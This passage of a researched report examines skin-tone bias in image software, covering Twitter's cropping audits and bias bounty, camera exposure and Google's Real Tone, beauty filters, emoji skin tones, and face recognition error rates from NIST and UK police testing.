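Facebook made a similar error in a video recommendation. In June 2020 the Daily Mail uploaded a video of Black men in confrontations with white civilians and police officers. More than a year later, an automatic prompt asked viewers if they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates", according to Mediaite's *Facebook Apologizes for AI Labeling Video of Black Men*. Facebook apologised for "an unacceptable error". It switched off the topic recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause, as WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports. It is unclear from the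 prompt alone whether the software misread the men's faces or took the topic from something else, such as text attached to the video. Switching off the prompts hid the error from viewers, but if the system had filed the video under primates, it could have continued to do so.

### A missing head on Zoom

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted pictures of a video call in which Zoom removed his Black colleague's head whenever the colleague used a virtual background. Zoom showed Madland's own face correctly (EPIC, *Zoom, Twitter Failures Highlight Discriminatory Impact of Facial Recognition*, 2020).

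To put a picture behind someone, the software has to separate the person from the room. Madland blamed Zoom's face detection, in a post that Claire Goforth quotes in the Daily Dot. According to a caption in the NZ Herald, the man's head reappeared once he placed a pale globe behind him. Either a face detector that needs contrast or a fault in tracing the edge of the head could explain this. A complaint on Zoom's own forum, *Zoom does not recognize black people hair*, supports the second explanation. The software cut off a Black teacher's hair and left her looking bald, so it had kept her face but drawn her outline in the wrong place. The man had to find the globe workaround himself, and it is unclear whether later versions of Zoom fixed the fault.

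### How Twitter chose what to show

Madland's posts also exposed a fault in Twitter's automatic preview, which showed him but cropped his colleague out of the pictures. Other users then tested the preview with their own pictures, and the most popular of these posts drew hundreds of thousands of likes and retweets, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter’s decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021).

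Twitter cropped photos to keep them at a consistent size in the timeline. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane explain in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* that until 2018 its software looked for faces. It then switched to saliency, an estimate of how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. The saliency model was trained on eye-tracking data, which record where people look when they are shown images.

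*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the company's own study, describes how its software cropped pictures. The software laid a grid over the picture, and a model gave each point a saliency score. The software then trimmed either the height or the width, keeping the highest-scoring point inside the frame. If the left and right halves had nearly the same scores, it cropped around the centre instead. The procedure doesn't use race or skin tone, but when a picture contains two faces, it can choose a point on only one of them.

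In the most famous test, a user placed portraits of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell far apart on a tall white strip, so that only one would fit in the preview. Twitter's preview showed McConnell. When Prabhu and colleagues later ran the same picture through other companies' software, Google's selected Obama, and Apple's gave its highest score to a point on McConnell's red tie.

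One user pointed out that single examples can't establish a systematic bias, so Vinay Prabhu tested 92 pairs of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection. *Who gets previewed?* (Masters of Media, 2020) described his experiment. The portraits had plain white backgrounds, and the crop landed on Black faces more often than on white ones, the opposite of what the viral posts suggested.

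Dantley Davis, Twitter's chief design officer, said that the problem was "100% our fault", but the company also said that its earlier tests had found no racial or gender bias. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that for each comparison, such as white with Black faces, staff made 200 pictures of two faces and counted how often each face got the highest score. That was too few pictures, because with 200 trials, chance alone can easily move the result seven percentage points either way from an even split. If the true split was 54 to 46, as a larger study soon found, a test of this size would have detected the difference only about one time in five.

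### Twitter's study and an outside audit

For the larger study, Yee and colleagues collected photographs of celebrities through Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and sorted them into four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They joined random photographs from two groups side by side, ran the saliency model and recorded which photograph contained the highest score. They did this 10,000 times for each of the six pairings. If the model favored neither group in a pairing, each group's photographs would contain the highest score half the time.

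Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported that its cropping model selected white people over Black people 54% of the time and women over men 58% of the time. The model selected white women over Black women 57% of the time, white men over Black men 52% of the time, and white women over Black men 63.5% of the time.

These figures have a margin of error of about one point, which covers only the random pairing of photographs within the collection. Different photographs could give quite different results, as Prabhu and colleagues found. They used Chicago portraits with neutral expressions, resized to match the tall format of the Obama picture, with a white panel between the two faces. They ran 500 pictures for each pairing through software from three companies. Each cell below gives the number of crops that kept the white face, followed by the number that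 kept the Black face.

| Pairing | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man, Black man | 294 / 206 | 128 / 265 | 137 / 363 |
| White woman, Black woman | 409 / 91 | 180 / 209 | 104 / 396 |
| White woman, Black man | 448 / 52 | 99 / 299 | 111 / 389 |
| White man, Black woman | 244 / 256 | 193 / 196 | 115 / 385 |

(Google's figures add up to less than 500 because the remaining crops landed on the white panel.) Twitter's software kept the white woman over the Black woman in 82% of these pictures, compared with 57% in Twitter's own study. Apple's software strongly favored the Black woman. Prabhu and colleagues warn against using such counts to rank the companies, because changing the proportions, lighting or background could change the counts greatly. A company could therefore choose test pictures to get the result it wanted.

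The two teams also disagreed about a complaint that the crop focused on women's bodies. Yee's team found that at most three crops in 100 missed the head, usually because of a detail such as a number on a sports shirt. Prabhu's team tested 336 red-carpet photographs of women in front of walls covered in logos, and 138 of the crops centred on the body.

The cause of the racial gap is uncertain. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and then compared the highest scores, the preference among men reversed to favour Black men, and the preference for white women shrank, so the gap depended on the combined picture. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, and the researchers suggest that the model responded to this contrast. Prabhu's first 92 trials, on white backgrounds, fit that explanation. His later audit fits it less well.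 It used the same collection of faces with white space between them, yet Twitter's crop mostly kept the white faces. Resizing may partly explain that result. Thong and colleagues had noticed that resizing affected the crop, so they kept the original proportions in their test of the same algorithm, which also showed a preference for lighter skin.

Using only the highest-scoring point made small differences matter more. If two faces score almost the same, the preview shows only the one with the slightly higher score every time somebody shares the picture. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for choosing the option with the highest value.

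### Would equal rates have been enough?

Twitter could have tried to adjust the model until it chose each group equally often. This standard is called demographic parity. In Yee and colleagues' version, group *a* has parity with group *b* if:

P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) > 1 − ε

R = 1 means the highest score falls on the person, A is the person's group, and ε is the shortfall the tester will tolerate. In Twitter's study, the ratio for Black women compared with white women was 43/57, or 0.75.

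Yee and colleagues argued that the crop could pass this test and still do harm, because the meaning of a crop depends on the picture. Cropping out the darker-skinned of two software engineers is a slight, but if the post is about two criminals, the harm may come from showing that person. An average over thousands of pictures can't show this difference. The researchers also rejected the assumption that every picture has one best crop that eye-tracking data can predict, and objected that automatic cropping took away people's control over how they presented themselves.

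The argument is persuasive for previews because Twitter could easily show the whole picture instead. It is weaker where software has to select. The counts were also useful, since without them Twitter would have had only anecdotes and an earlier test that had found nothing.

The team considered several ways to keep some form of cropping. Picking the point at random, weighted by score, would produce unpredictable crops. Averaging the highest-scoring points could centre the preview on the empty space between two people. Asking users to choose the point would give them full control but also more work.

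In May 2021, after a trial that began in March, Twitter started showing standard-proportion photos in full on its iPhone and Android apps, with an accurate preview before posting. Later that year, a spokesperson said the company had "mostly eliminated" the saliency algorithm, according to ZDNet's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* (2021). Removing the feature solved the problem for ordinary group photos, but Twitter had warned that very long or wide pictures, a category that includes the 583-by-3,000-pixel Obama and McConnell strip, might need different treatment.

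### The bias bounty

Technology companies often pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. In the summer of 2021 Twitter applied the idea to bias. It released the saliency model and its cropping code and gave entrants a week to find harms that its own staff had missed, as Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) explains. Four judges scored the entries by the type of harm, its severity and the number of people affected. The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

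Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500. He generated realistic faces, varied their features and compared the model's responses. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reports that the model favoured people who looked slim and young, with light or warm skin colour, smooth skin and stereotypically feminine features. Varying generated faces isolates the effect of a feature better than comparing photographs of celebrities, which differ in dozens of ways at once. But a face generator may change more than the intended feature, and Kulynych said that the contest left too little time for rigour.

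HALT AI came second for showing that the crop sometimes left out people with grey hair, dark skin or wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad came third for finding that the model favoured Latin over Arabic script. Vincenzo di Cicco found that the model favoured emoji with lighter skin, which suggests that the bias extended beyond photographs of real people.

The entries arrived after Twitter had begun withdrawing the crop, and the company told ZDNet that the goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product". They may have been more useful to others, because Twitter concluded that the model had often learned its biases from the eye-tracking data, which any company building similar software can use. Kulynych thought bounties could reveal harms years before academic papers did, but he saw a limit to them because some harms follow from what a company wants its product to do. A company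 that profits from clickbait, for example, may not regard its spread as a bug.

### Who appears in image search

Testers have to judge image search, like image generators, by the mix of people across many results. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), an early example, examined the top 100 Google images for a range of occupations. Raters using the Fitzpatrick types classed 52% of the images as showing fair skin and 10% as showing dark skin. The rest had no usable label. Fair-skinned people dominated the results regardless of the share of Black people in the occupation.

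For *Perceptions in Pixels* (2024), Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues collected the image searches of 643 US residents in late 2020. They found 1,481 that could return pictures of almost anyone, after excluding searches for named people and searches with words such as "women" or "Black". More than 30% of the 1,481 were about fashion. In August 2022 they ran the searches on Google and Bing. Paid workers then used the Monk scale to rate the skin tone of faces in the top 15 results for 220 of the searches.

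Shade 2 of 10 was the most common on both search engines, and about two-thirds of the images were at shade 3 or lighter. The average shade in each of the 15 search categories was lighter than 5.5, the middle of the scale. The researchers used that midpoint as a benchmark because they had no population figures for Monk shades, but it is a poor one. About 59% of US residents are white, by the census figures they cite, so the results may be only mildly skewed for an American audience. They are far too light compared with the world's population.

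The ratings are also uncertain. The workers agreed much less about skin tone than about gender or age, and those with lighter skin tended to choose lighter shades. Most of the workers in Gleason and colleagues' sample were light-skinned. The lightest Monk shades are paler than any skin Cook and colleagues measured, so a rating of 2 probably reflects bright photography as well as pale skin.

Black participants used the word "Black" in about one in ten of their searches for people, compared with one in a hundred for everyone else. Some may have needed the word to find pictures of people who looked like them. In earlier experiments that Gleason and colleagues describe, changing the race and gender of the people in search results affected how interested users were in an occupation and whether they expected to feel valued in it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* adds that online pictures of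 this kind make up much of the training data for image generators.

Pinterest and Google have added filters that let people narrow their results by skin tone. A filter can save some users from adding an extra word to their search, but it doesn't change the results for anyone who doesn't use it. It also depends on software that sorts pictures by skin tone, and many existing classifiers do this badly. Gleason and colleagues note that Pinterest has gone further by diversifying its search results and recommendations, including for people who don't use a filter.

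## Why have cameras, beauty filters and emoji been criticised?

Critics have found that phone cameras and beauty filters often produce worse results for darker skin. Before anyone uploads a picture, the camera software chooses its exposure and colours, and a beauty filter may then smooth, reshape and lighten the face. Critics have also complained that emoji for years included very few dark-skinned people.

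### Exposing a dark face

Imatest, a company that makes camera-testing equipment, reproduced the camera problem in its laboratory. Borek, Schwartz and Spooner (2024), in *Evaluating Camera Performance in Face-Present Scenes with Diverse Skin Tones*, tested three webcams on two mannequin heads, one dark and one light. They placed each head beside a chart of 24 known colours under the same lamp and left the cameras on their default settings. One webcam ignored faces and set its exposure for the scene as a whole, so the dark face came out severely underexposed. The other two detected the face and adjusted the exposure to suit it. That made the dark face visible but overexposed everything around it. On one of these webcams, the average colour error on the chart was 20 units with the dark head and 3.5 with the light one. (The units come from a refined version of the CIELAB distance.)

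A test using only the colour chart would have missed the first webcam's fault, because the webcam's chart errors were nearly the same whichever head was beside the chart. In a later mannequin test, the average chart error rose from 9.2 with no head to 18.4 with a dark head, and fell to 5.9 with a light head.

Newer phones can brighten a face without brightening the whole picture. Borek and colleagues tested three phones and the three webcams on ten life-size printed faces, made with an image generator and adjusted to match the Monk shades. Errors in the lightness of the face and the colours of the chart tended to be larger for the darker faces, and varied more from device to device. Printed paper is flat and doesn't scatter light as skin does, but Borek, Limbocker and Monk (2026) concluded in *Validation of Skin Tone Test Charts with Real Human Data* that well-printed faces are good enough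 for repeatable laboratory tests, though they still recommend final tests on people. Imatest sells such charts, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Studies of people's preferences have found a similar bias. For its *Smartphone portrait photography and skin-tone rendering study*, the camera-testing company DXOMARK photographed 83 ordinary people in 405 scenes in 2023, using three leading phones and a professional photographer. The 83 models, 30 photographers and 10 company experts then picked out the pictures they would not want to post on social media. DXOMARK scored each picture from 0, if more than half of them rejected it, to 100, if nobody did. The average score was 61, and it fell as the models' skin got darker.

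Every group of respondents gave lower scores to pictures of darker-skinned people, so harsher scoring by dark-skinned respondents doesn't fully explain the result. The lower scores could partly reflect a shared preference for lighter faces. But in one of DXOMARK's examples, people were equally satisfied with one phone's pictures of a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned model in the same scene, while another phone underexposed the darker-skinned model. That suggests the camera software caused at least part of the difference.

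### Google's Real Tone

In *Image equity*, Koenigsberger (2021) announced Real Tone, Google's attempt to fix these problems in its own phones, starting with the Pixel 6. A camera has to find a face before it can adjust to it, so Google trained its face detector on a wider range of people and lighting. It changed the automatic white balance to improve how skin colour appears, and the automatic exposure so that faces would not look unnaturally bright or dark. It also added an algorithm to reduce the effect of stray light, which scatters inside a camera and puts a pale haze over the picture that affects dark skin most. Another change made portraits sharper, because people with darker skin often complained of blur.

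Koenigsberger, who led the work, names seven of the photographers and other image-makers who advised Google. In a survey comparing leading phones, Google's advisers rated the Pixel 6 best for people of colour. Their rating is weak evidence because they had helped tune the camera to their own taste.

For a later version, Google worked with image-makers from Britain, Australia, India and Laos. *How we tested Guided Frame and Real Tone on Pixel* (McHugh-Johnson, 2024) describes how staff gave them early phones and asked them to take pictures in situations where cameras had usually failed people with dark skin. Staff also watched them edit their photographs to see whether they adjusted exposure or colour first. Their complaints included unnatural hair texture and colour from the surroundings tinting skin.

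Tests from outside Google have had mixed results. In ABC7 News' *Image equity*, two people preferred the Pixel 6's picture of them to those from an iPhone and a Samsung phone. For *Cameras struggle with dark skin* in the Washington Post, Velazco (2022) photographed three pairs of people in San Francisco with a Pixel 7 Pro and its two main rivals. One couple preferred the Pixel's close-up but the iPhone's picture with a bright tree behind them. A man in the second couple found the iPhone most accurate and the Pixel somewhat overexposed. The third pair, a mother and daughter in front of a bright shop display at night, thought the Pixel washed them out, and the mother said it made her look "ashy". Over the previous year, Google had added more than 10,000 images to the data for tuning its cameras, partly to improve pictures of darker skin in low light.

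The laboratory evidence is more favourable. In *Equity in Camera Technologies*, Borek (2024) identifies one of the phones in the printed-face test as the Pixel 6 Pro. It did better than the webcams and two newer phones from other makers, and it didn't brighten the whole scene when the face was dark. In DXOMARK's *Understanding portrait preferences*, 75 people in Riyadh judged 90 portrait scenes with fair, medium and dark skin. They liked the Pixel 9a best overall, ahead of the more expensive iPhone 17 Pro and phones from Tecno and Samsung. They preferred the Tecno indoors, and most of the phones still had trouble with darker skin indoors and in low light.

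Together, these tests suggest that Pixel phones are among the better phones for photographing darker skin. They can't show how much of that is due to Real Tone, because the phones also differ in their lenses, sensors and general style. The best test would be to photograph the same people on one phone with the Real Tone changes switched on and off, but only Google could easily do this.

Real Tone also included an update to the one-tap "enhance" button in Google Photos. Automatic correction of this kind is hard to test fairly, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks* (2026) found in an audit of small retouching models on 70,000 face pictures. The researchers altered the pictures, had a model correct them and compared the results with the originals. When the altered pictures were bright, the remaining colour shift was 8.1 units for light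 skin and 4.9 for dark skin. The model seemed to treat light skin worse because the brightening had pushed some colours past the maximum a pixel can record. Even an exact reversal would have left a shift of 9.8 units in light skin, but only 0.9 in dark skin. The model had therefore done about as well as possible on light skin, while the error it left on dark skin was mostly recoverable. With less bright pictures, it improved the colour of dark skin and made that of light skin slightly worse. The researchers had first attributed the whole colour cast to the model, but corrected this after the analysis.

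### Collecting faces for the Pixel 4

In 2019 Google wanted more varied training pictures so that face unlock on its upcoming Pixel 4 phone would work for all skin tones. It hired workers through the recruitment firm Randstad to offer people $5 gift cards in return for scans of their faces. That October the New York Daily News reported that the workers had targeted people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and misled them.

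According to the newspaper's account, as retold by Vice, supervisors told workers to present the scan as a "selfie game" and, if people asked whether the phone was taking a video, to say that it wasn't really. The workers also approached students and people attending the BET Awards, a ceremony honouring Black entertainers. Kahn (2019), in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?*, adds that many of the people later said they had not known the forms they signed allowed this use of their faces. *City worker saw homeless people lined up to get $5 gift card* quotes a follow-up report about a photograph of the queue in an Atlanta park.

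It is unclear who decided to target homeless people. Kahn reports that, according to some workers, the instruction came from Google managers, who thought homeless people were unlikely to talk to the media. But DiversityInc cites a Daily News source who said that no Google manager was present when Randstad gave workers that advice. Vice reports that Google took part in conference calls about the data collection and was present when workers were told to seek out people with darker skin. That instruction is easier to defend, because a company can't fix a gap in its data without looking for the people who are missing.

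Google suspended the project and said it was investigating. It told Vice that the alleged conduct broke its rules on truthfulness and consent, and that it needed a diverse sample to make the feature fair and secure. Atlanta's city attorney, Nina Hickson, wrote to the company demanding an explanation.

The people in the queue bore the burden of a fix that would mainly benefit Google and its customers. A face scan is also more sensitive than most data, because people can't change their face if the scan leaks or someone misuses it. More money would not have solved this problem, because people can't consent to a recording they don't know about. Kahn writes that IBM had made a different mistake earlier that year, when it took a million faces from Flickr and other public websites for a more diverse dataset without asking the people pictured.

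Some critics object to the aim as well as the method. Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition* quotes Malkia Devich Cyril of MediaJustice, a US racial justice organisation, who argued that nobody should make face recognition easier to use against people of colour. The objection is strong for police searches but weaker for unlocking a phone, where a failure mostly inconveniences or exposes the phone's owner. However, a company could use the same data for both purposes.

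### How a beauty filter lightens skin

A beauty filter first finds the face and then its landmarks, points such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the lips and the jawline. It can use these to stretch or shrink parts of the picture, for instance to enlarge the eyes or narrow the nose. It smooths the skin by blurring small differences between neighbouring pixels while keeping strong edges, such as those of the eyes. It may also change the colour or brightness of the skin, or add make-up. In a filter of this kind, somebody has chosen each change, including any lightening of the skin.

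Other filters learn their changes from examples. A developer might give a neural network one set of faces labelled attractive and another set of ordinary faces, and train it to make the second set look more like the first. This training doesn't separate differences related to beauty from any other differences between the two sets, so if most of the "attractive" faces have light skin, the network can learn to lighten dark faces. Suppose the attractive faces have an average L* of 65 and a user's skin has an L* of 40. A filter that moves every feature halfway towards the average would raise it to 52.5, which is an obvious change. A user whose skin had an L* of 65 would see no change in lightness, and neither would a developer who tested the filter only on such users.

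This appears to be roughly what happened at FaceApp, a photo app that became very popular in early 2017. Its "hot" filter was supposed to make people more attractive, but users complained that it lightened their skin and changed their features (The Fader, *The CEO Of FaceApp Has Apologized For Its Skin-Whitening “Hot” Filter*, 2017). The founder, Yaroslav Goncharov, apologised for an "unquestionably serious issue" and said it was an unintended effect of bias in the training set. His explanation is plausible, but trying the filter on a few dark-skinned people would have exposed the fault before release.

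FaceApp first renamed the filter "Spark" to remove the suggestion that lighter skin was better, and Goncharov told The Independent that the company was working on a complete fix. The renamed filter still lightened skin, according to a BBC Newsbeat report in the AI Incident Database. In August the company introduced filters that changed a person's apparent ethnicity, and after more criticism Goncharov promised to remove them within hours, Fortune (2017) reports.

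### A test of Instagram filters

Complaints about single filters don't show how common the problem is. In 2024 researchers in Spain and Germany published a larger test of eight popular Instagram filters. Instagram users with thousands of followers had made the filters, so the results reflect those users' tastes more than any decision by the company. The researchers chose 3,164 selfie-like photographs, about 450 from each of seven racial groups, and compared the original and filtered versions using two models that estimate a person's race from a photograph.

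Filters also blur skin, and blurring alone could cause such a model to make errors. As a control, the researchers blurred the original pictures without applying a filter. The table shows the share of each group that one of the models classed as white. The last column gives the results for the stronger of two blurs.

| Group | Original | Filtered | Blurred only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino Hispanic | 8.2% | 34.1% | 14.4% |
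| Middle Eastern | 16.0% | 35.0% | 24.1% |
| Indian | 0.9% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| East Asian | 0.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Black | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| White | 78.5% | 84.4% | 80.6% |

The filters clearly made Latino and Middle Eastern faces look whiter to the model, much more than blurring did. The second model gave the same result for both groups. For Black faces, the filters had no more effect than blurring.

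The filters may still have lightened Black people's skin. The model could class a dark-skinned Black person as Black from other features, even if a filter had lightened their skin by several Monk shades. Comparing skin colour before and after filtering would have revealed any lightening.

In a more limited test of brightness, the researchers found the 5% of pixels in each picture that mattered most to the model's guess and measured how much the filter had brightened them. With the first model, these pixels had brightened more in pictures that it newly classed as white after filtering than in those it classified correctly both before and after. With the second model, the difference was too small to rule out chance. In some pictures, the model changed its guess to white although the area it relied on had not become brighter, so changes to the eyes, nose and mouth probably contributed too.

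### Whose choice is it?

Defenders of beauty filters can point out that people choose to use them and many want lighter skin. This preference has Asian as well as Western roots. Asian poetry praised pale, smooth skin for centuries, and people in India associated fair skin with the upper castes before colonial rule. Defenders can therefore argue that a company that refused to offer lightening would be imposing its own taste on its customers.

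The argument works best for a control that is labelled as skin lightening and is off by default. It doesn't work for FaceApp, whose users had asked to look "hot". One wrote, in a post quoted by Digital Trends, that he picked the filter "not knowing that it would make me white". It also doesn't cover filters that are on by default. *Beauty Filters* (Opitz, 2020) cites the blogger Melissa Wells, who criticised Samsung for building an automatic beauty filter into its phone cameras. Many people never change a default setting, and some may not realise that the camera has altered their face.

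Even a well-informed choice can be the result of colourism. MIT Technology Review's *How digital beauty filters perpetuate colorism* (2021) describes Lise, who came to blame her dark skin for the abuse she suffered. Her mother, aunts and friends used skin-lightening creams, and social media seemed to confirm that lighter was better. A clear label would not remove that pressure, but it would let people smooth their skin or brighten a dim picture without also becoming paler, which a single "beauty" button does not allow.

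### Yellow hands and brown hands

Emoji raise the question of defaults in a simpler form because they don't involve photographs. In the early 2010s, nearly all human emoji on most phones had light skin. In 2015 the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital text, added five skin tone modifiers. A modifier is a character that follows an emoji, and the phone draws the two as a single hand or face in the chosen skin tone. Without a modifier, the emoji appears in a colour no human has, usually yellow.

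The five emoji skin tones follow the Fitzpatrick scale, with types I and II merged into the lightest. The scale's weaknesses matter less for emoji than in a test of face recognition, because users only need a tone they are happy with. But people with brown or black skin have just two or three tones to choose from.

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh studied how people on Twitter used emoji skin-tone modifiers. People with darker skin in their profile photographs used them more often than people with lighter skin, and most users picked a tone close to their own. The same group later showed social media posts to 488 people and asked about the writers. Readers treated a toned emoji as a clue to the writer's identity. They also associated the yellow emoji with white writers, and this association was stronger among white readers.

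Yellow is therefore less neutral than its designers intended. If darker-skinned people add a skin tone more often, a yellow hand is somewhat more likely to come from a white person, and readers may have learned this from experience. A green or purple default would probably not help for long, because the same habit would lead readers to associate the new colour with white people too.

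## Does face recognition make more mistakes on darker skin?

Several large tests have found that face recognition systems make more false matches for Black people than for white people, and often more for Asian people too. The gap varies greatly between systems and between settings of the same system, and some recent tests found no significant gap. Nearly all of these tests sorted people by race, ethnicity or country of birth, so they give only indirect evidence about skin tone.

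### From a face to a score

A face recognition system first finds the face in a picture and locates points such as the eyes. It then straightens the face and crops it to a standard size. A neural network converts the result into a template, a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many pictures of each person, so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

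To compare two faces, the system computes a similarity score from their templates. A common method treats each template as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If templates had only two numbers, the templates (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. The operator sets a match threshold, the score above which the system reports two images as a possible match. Developers scale their scores differently, so a threshold of 0.8 may be strict in one product and lax in another.

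A phone compares the face in front of it only with its owner's template. A police search compares one picture with every face in a database and lists the closest. Either system can miss a match because two pictures of the same person score below the similarity threshold, or report a false match because pictures of two different people score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses. A miss may lock someone out of their phone or leave a suspect unidentified, while a false match in a police search can put an innocent person under suspicion.

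NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that misses depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, which suffers when dark skin is underexposed, for example. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, because some algorithms give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. A small shift in scores can produce a large gap in false match rates. Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.3 in one group and 0.4 in another. At a threshold of 0.7, about 3 in 100,000 comparisons give a false match in the first group and about 135 in the second.

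A search of a large database gives the system many chances to go wrong. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, independently of the others, the chance that a search of *N* images returns at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With *f* at one in a million, a search of 10,000 images returns a false match 1% of the time, and a search of 180,000 images does so 16% of the time. Testers measure this as the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a possible match. NIST cautions that some search algorithms don't follow the formula, so testers have to run real searches.

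### Gender Shades and its re-audit

The best-known study of skin tone and face software, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. It did not test face matching. The researchers collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and sorted them into lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and darker skin (types IV to VI).

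All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's misclassified the gender of 20.8% of them, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A company that checked only its overall accuracy could easily have overlooked this gap, and even separate results for women and for people with darker skin would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

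In a 2019 re-audit, *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test on newer versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The comparison suggests that public criticism pushed the companies named in the first study to improve, although by then they also knew what kind of test to prepare for. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove gender guessing from its face service.

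These results are weak evidence of how often a system confuses two people. Guessing someone's gender and recognising them are different tasks, and software can be bad at one and good at the other.

### NIST's tests of matching

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) examined matching itself on a much larger scale, running 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs from American police and immigration records. The police mugshots included each person's race, but the other collections gave only country of birth. The researchers therefore limited much of the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable substitute for race.

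Many of the algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. False match rates were generally highest for people from Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe, but several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces. The rates of missed matches varied much less between groups.

The industry replies that error rates can differ by a large ratio and still both be low. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites one of NIST's examples, in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These are 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, but neither is above one in a thousand. That is a fair point about unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, but a database search makes many. By the formula above, the white men's rate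 of 0.01% would give a false match in 63% of searches of 10,000 images, and the Black women's rate of 0.1% would give one in practically all of them. Police searches need far stricter thresholds, and a gap between groups can persist even at those thresholds.

NIST now compares 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It pairs good portraits of different people from the same group. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. Pairing people within their own group makes the test harder and closer to cases where a system confuses someone with a lookalike.

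The most extreme figures in circulation come from comparisons of this kind. Verihubs, an identity-checking company, cites an example from NIST's 2022 follow-up report in which Nigerian women aged 65 and over had false matches in about 1 in 35 comparisons, while Polish men aged 35 to 50 had them in 1 in 25,000 at the same threshold. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a seller of face comparison software, credits the Federation of American Scientists with a similar figure. With the best-performing system of March 2025, false matches were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

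Such ratios combine the effects of age, sex and region, so they overstate the effect of race alone. NIST also calculates how much higher the rate is for East Africans than for Eastern Europeans after averaging over all ages and both sexes. This comparison is a better guide to racial differences, but it still does not measure skin tone.

Large gains in accuracy have not removed these gaps. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the leading algorithms in NIST's latest matching results had changed but the disparities remained. Slides by NIST's Patrick Grother chart the progress of one American developer's algorithms from 2017 to 2026 and list using a legacy algorithm as a risk. An organisation can easily take on that risk by buying good software and keeping it for years.

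### Guessing someone's age

Websites and shops increasingly use face software to check whether a customer is old enough. The software estimates an age from one photograph, without needing to identify the person, and the seller compares it with a limit. Because estimates are often off by a few years, a seller that must refuse under-18s might accept only people whose estimated age is above 25 and ask everyone else for identification.

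If the software overestimates one group's ages by two years, more of that group's children get through. If it underestimates their ages, more of the group's adults have to show identification.

NIST published a report on age estimation in May 2024, after testing six algorithms on about 11.5 million photographs. No algorithm was best for everyone. Errors were usually larger for women than for men and also varied with region of birth. The more recent *NIST age estimation results* (Singal, 2026) also reports no clear winner, because the ranking changes with the demographic group, the weight given to each age, the image resolution and the age limit. A seller therefore can't rely on an overall ranking, and needs results for customers like its own at the age limit it plans to use.

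### Testing Britain's police database

The UK has published unusually detailed evidence about police use of face recognition. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken when police detained people, and forces search it by face around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The pictures they search with come mostly from security cameras, phones, doorbells and social media. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it takes place after the event.

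The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the search software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, most of them from acting agencies and the rest police cadets. Of these, 168 described themselves as white, 111 as Black, 98 as Asian and 24 as mixed or other. The pictures included police-style portraits, smartphone and camera photographs, and selfies.

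The laboratory searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, which had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer. In a further 3,914 it did not, so any match the system returned was false.

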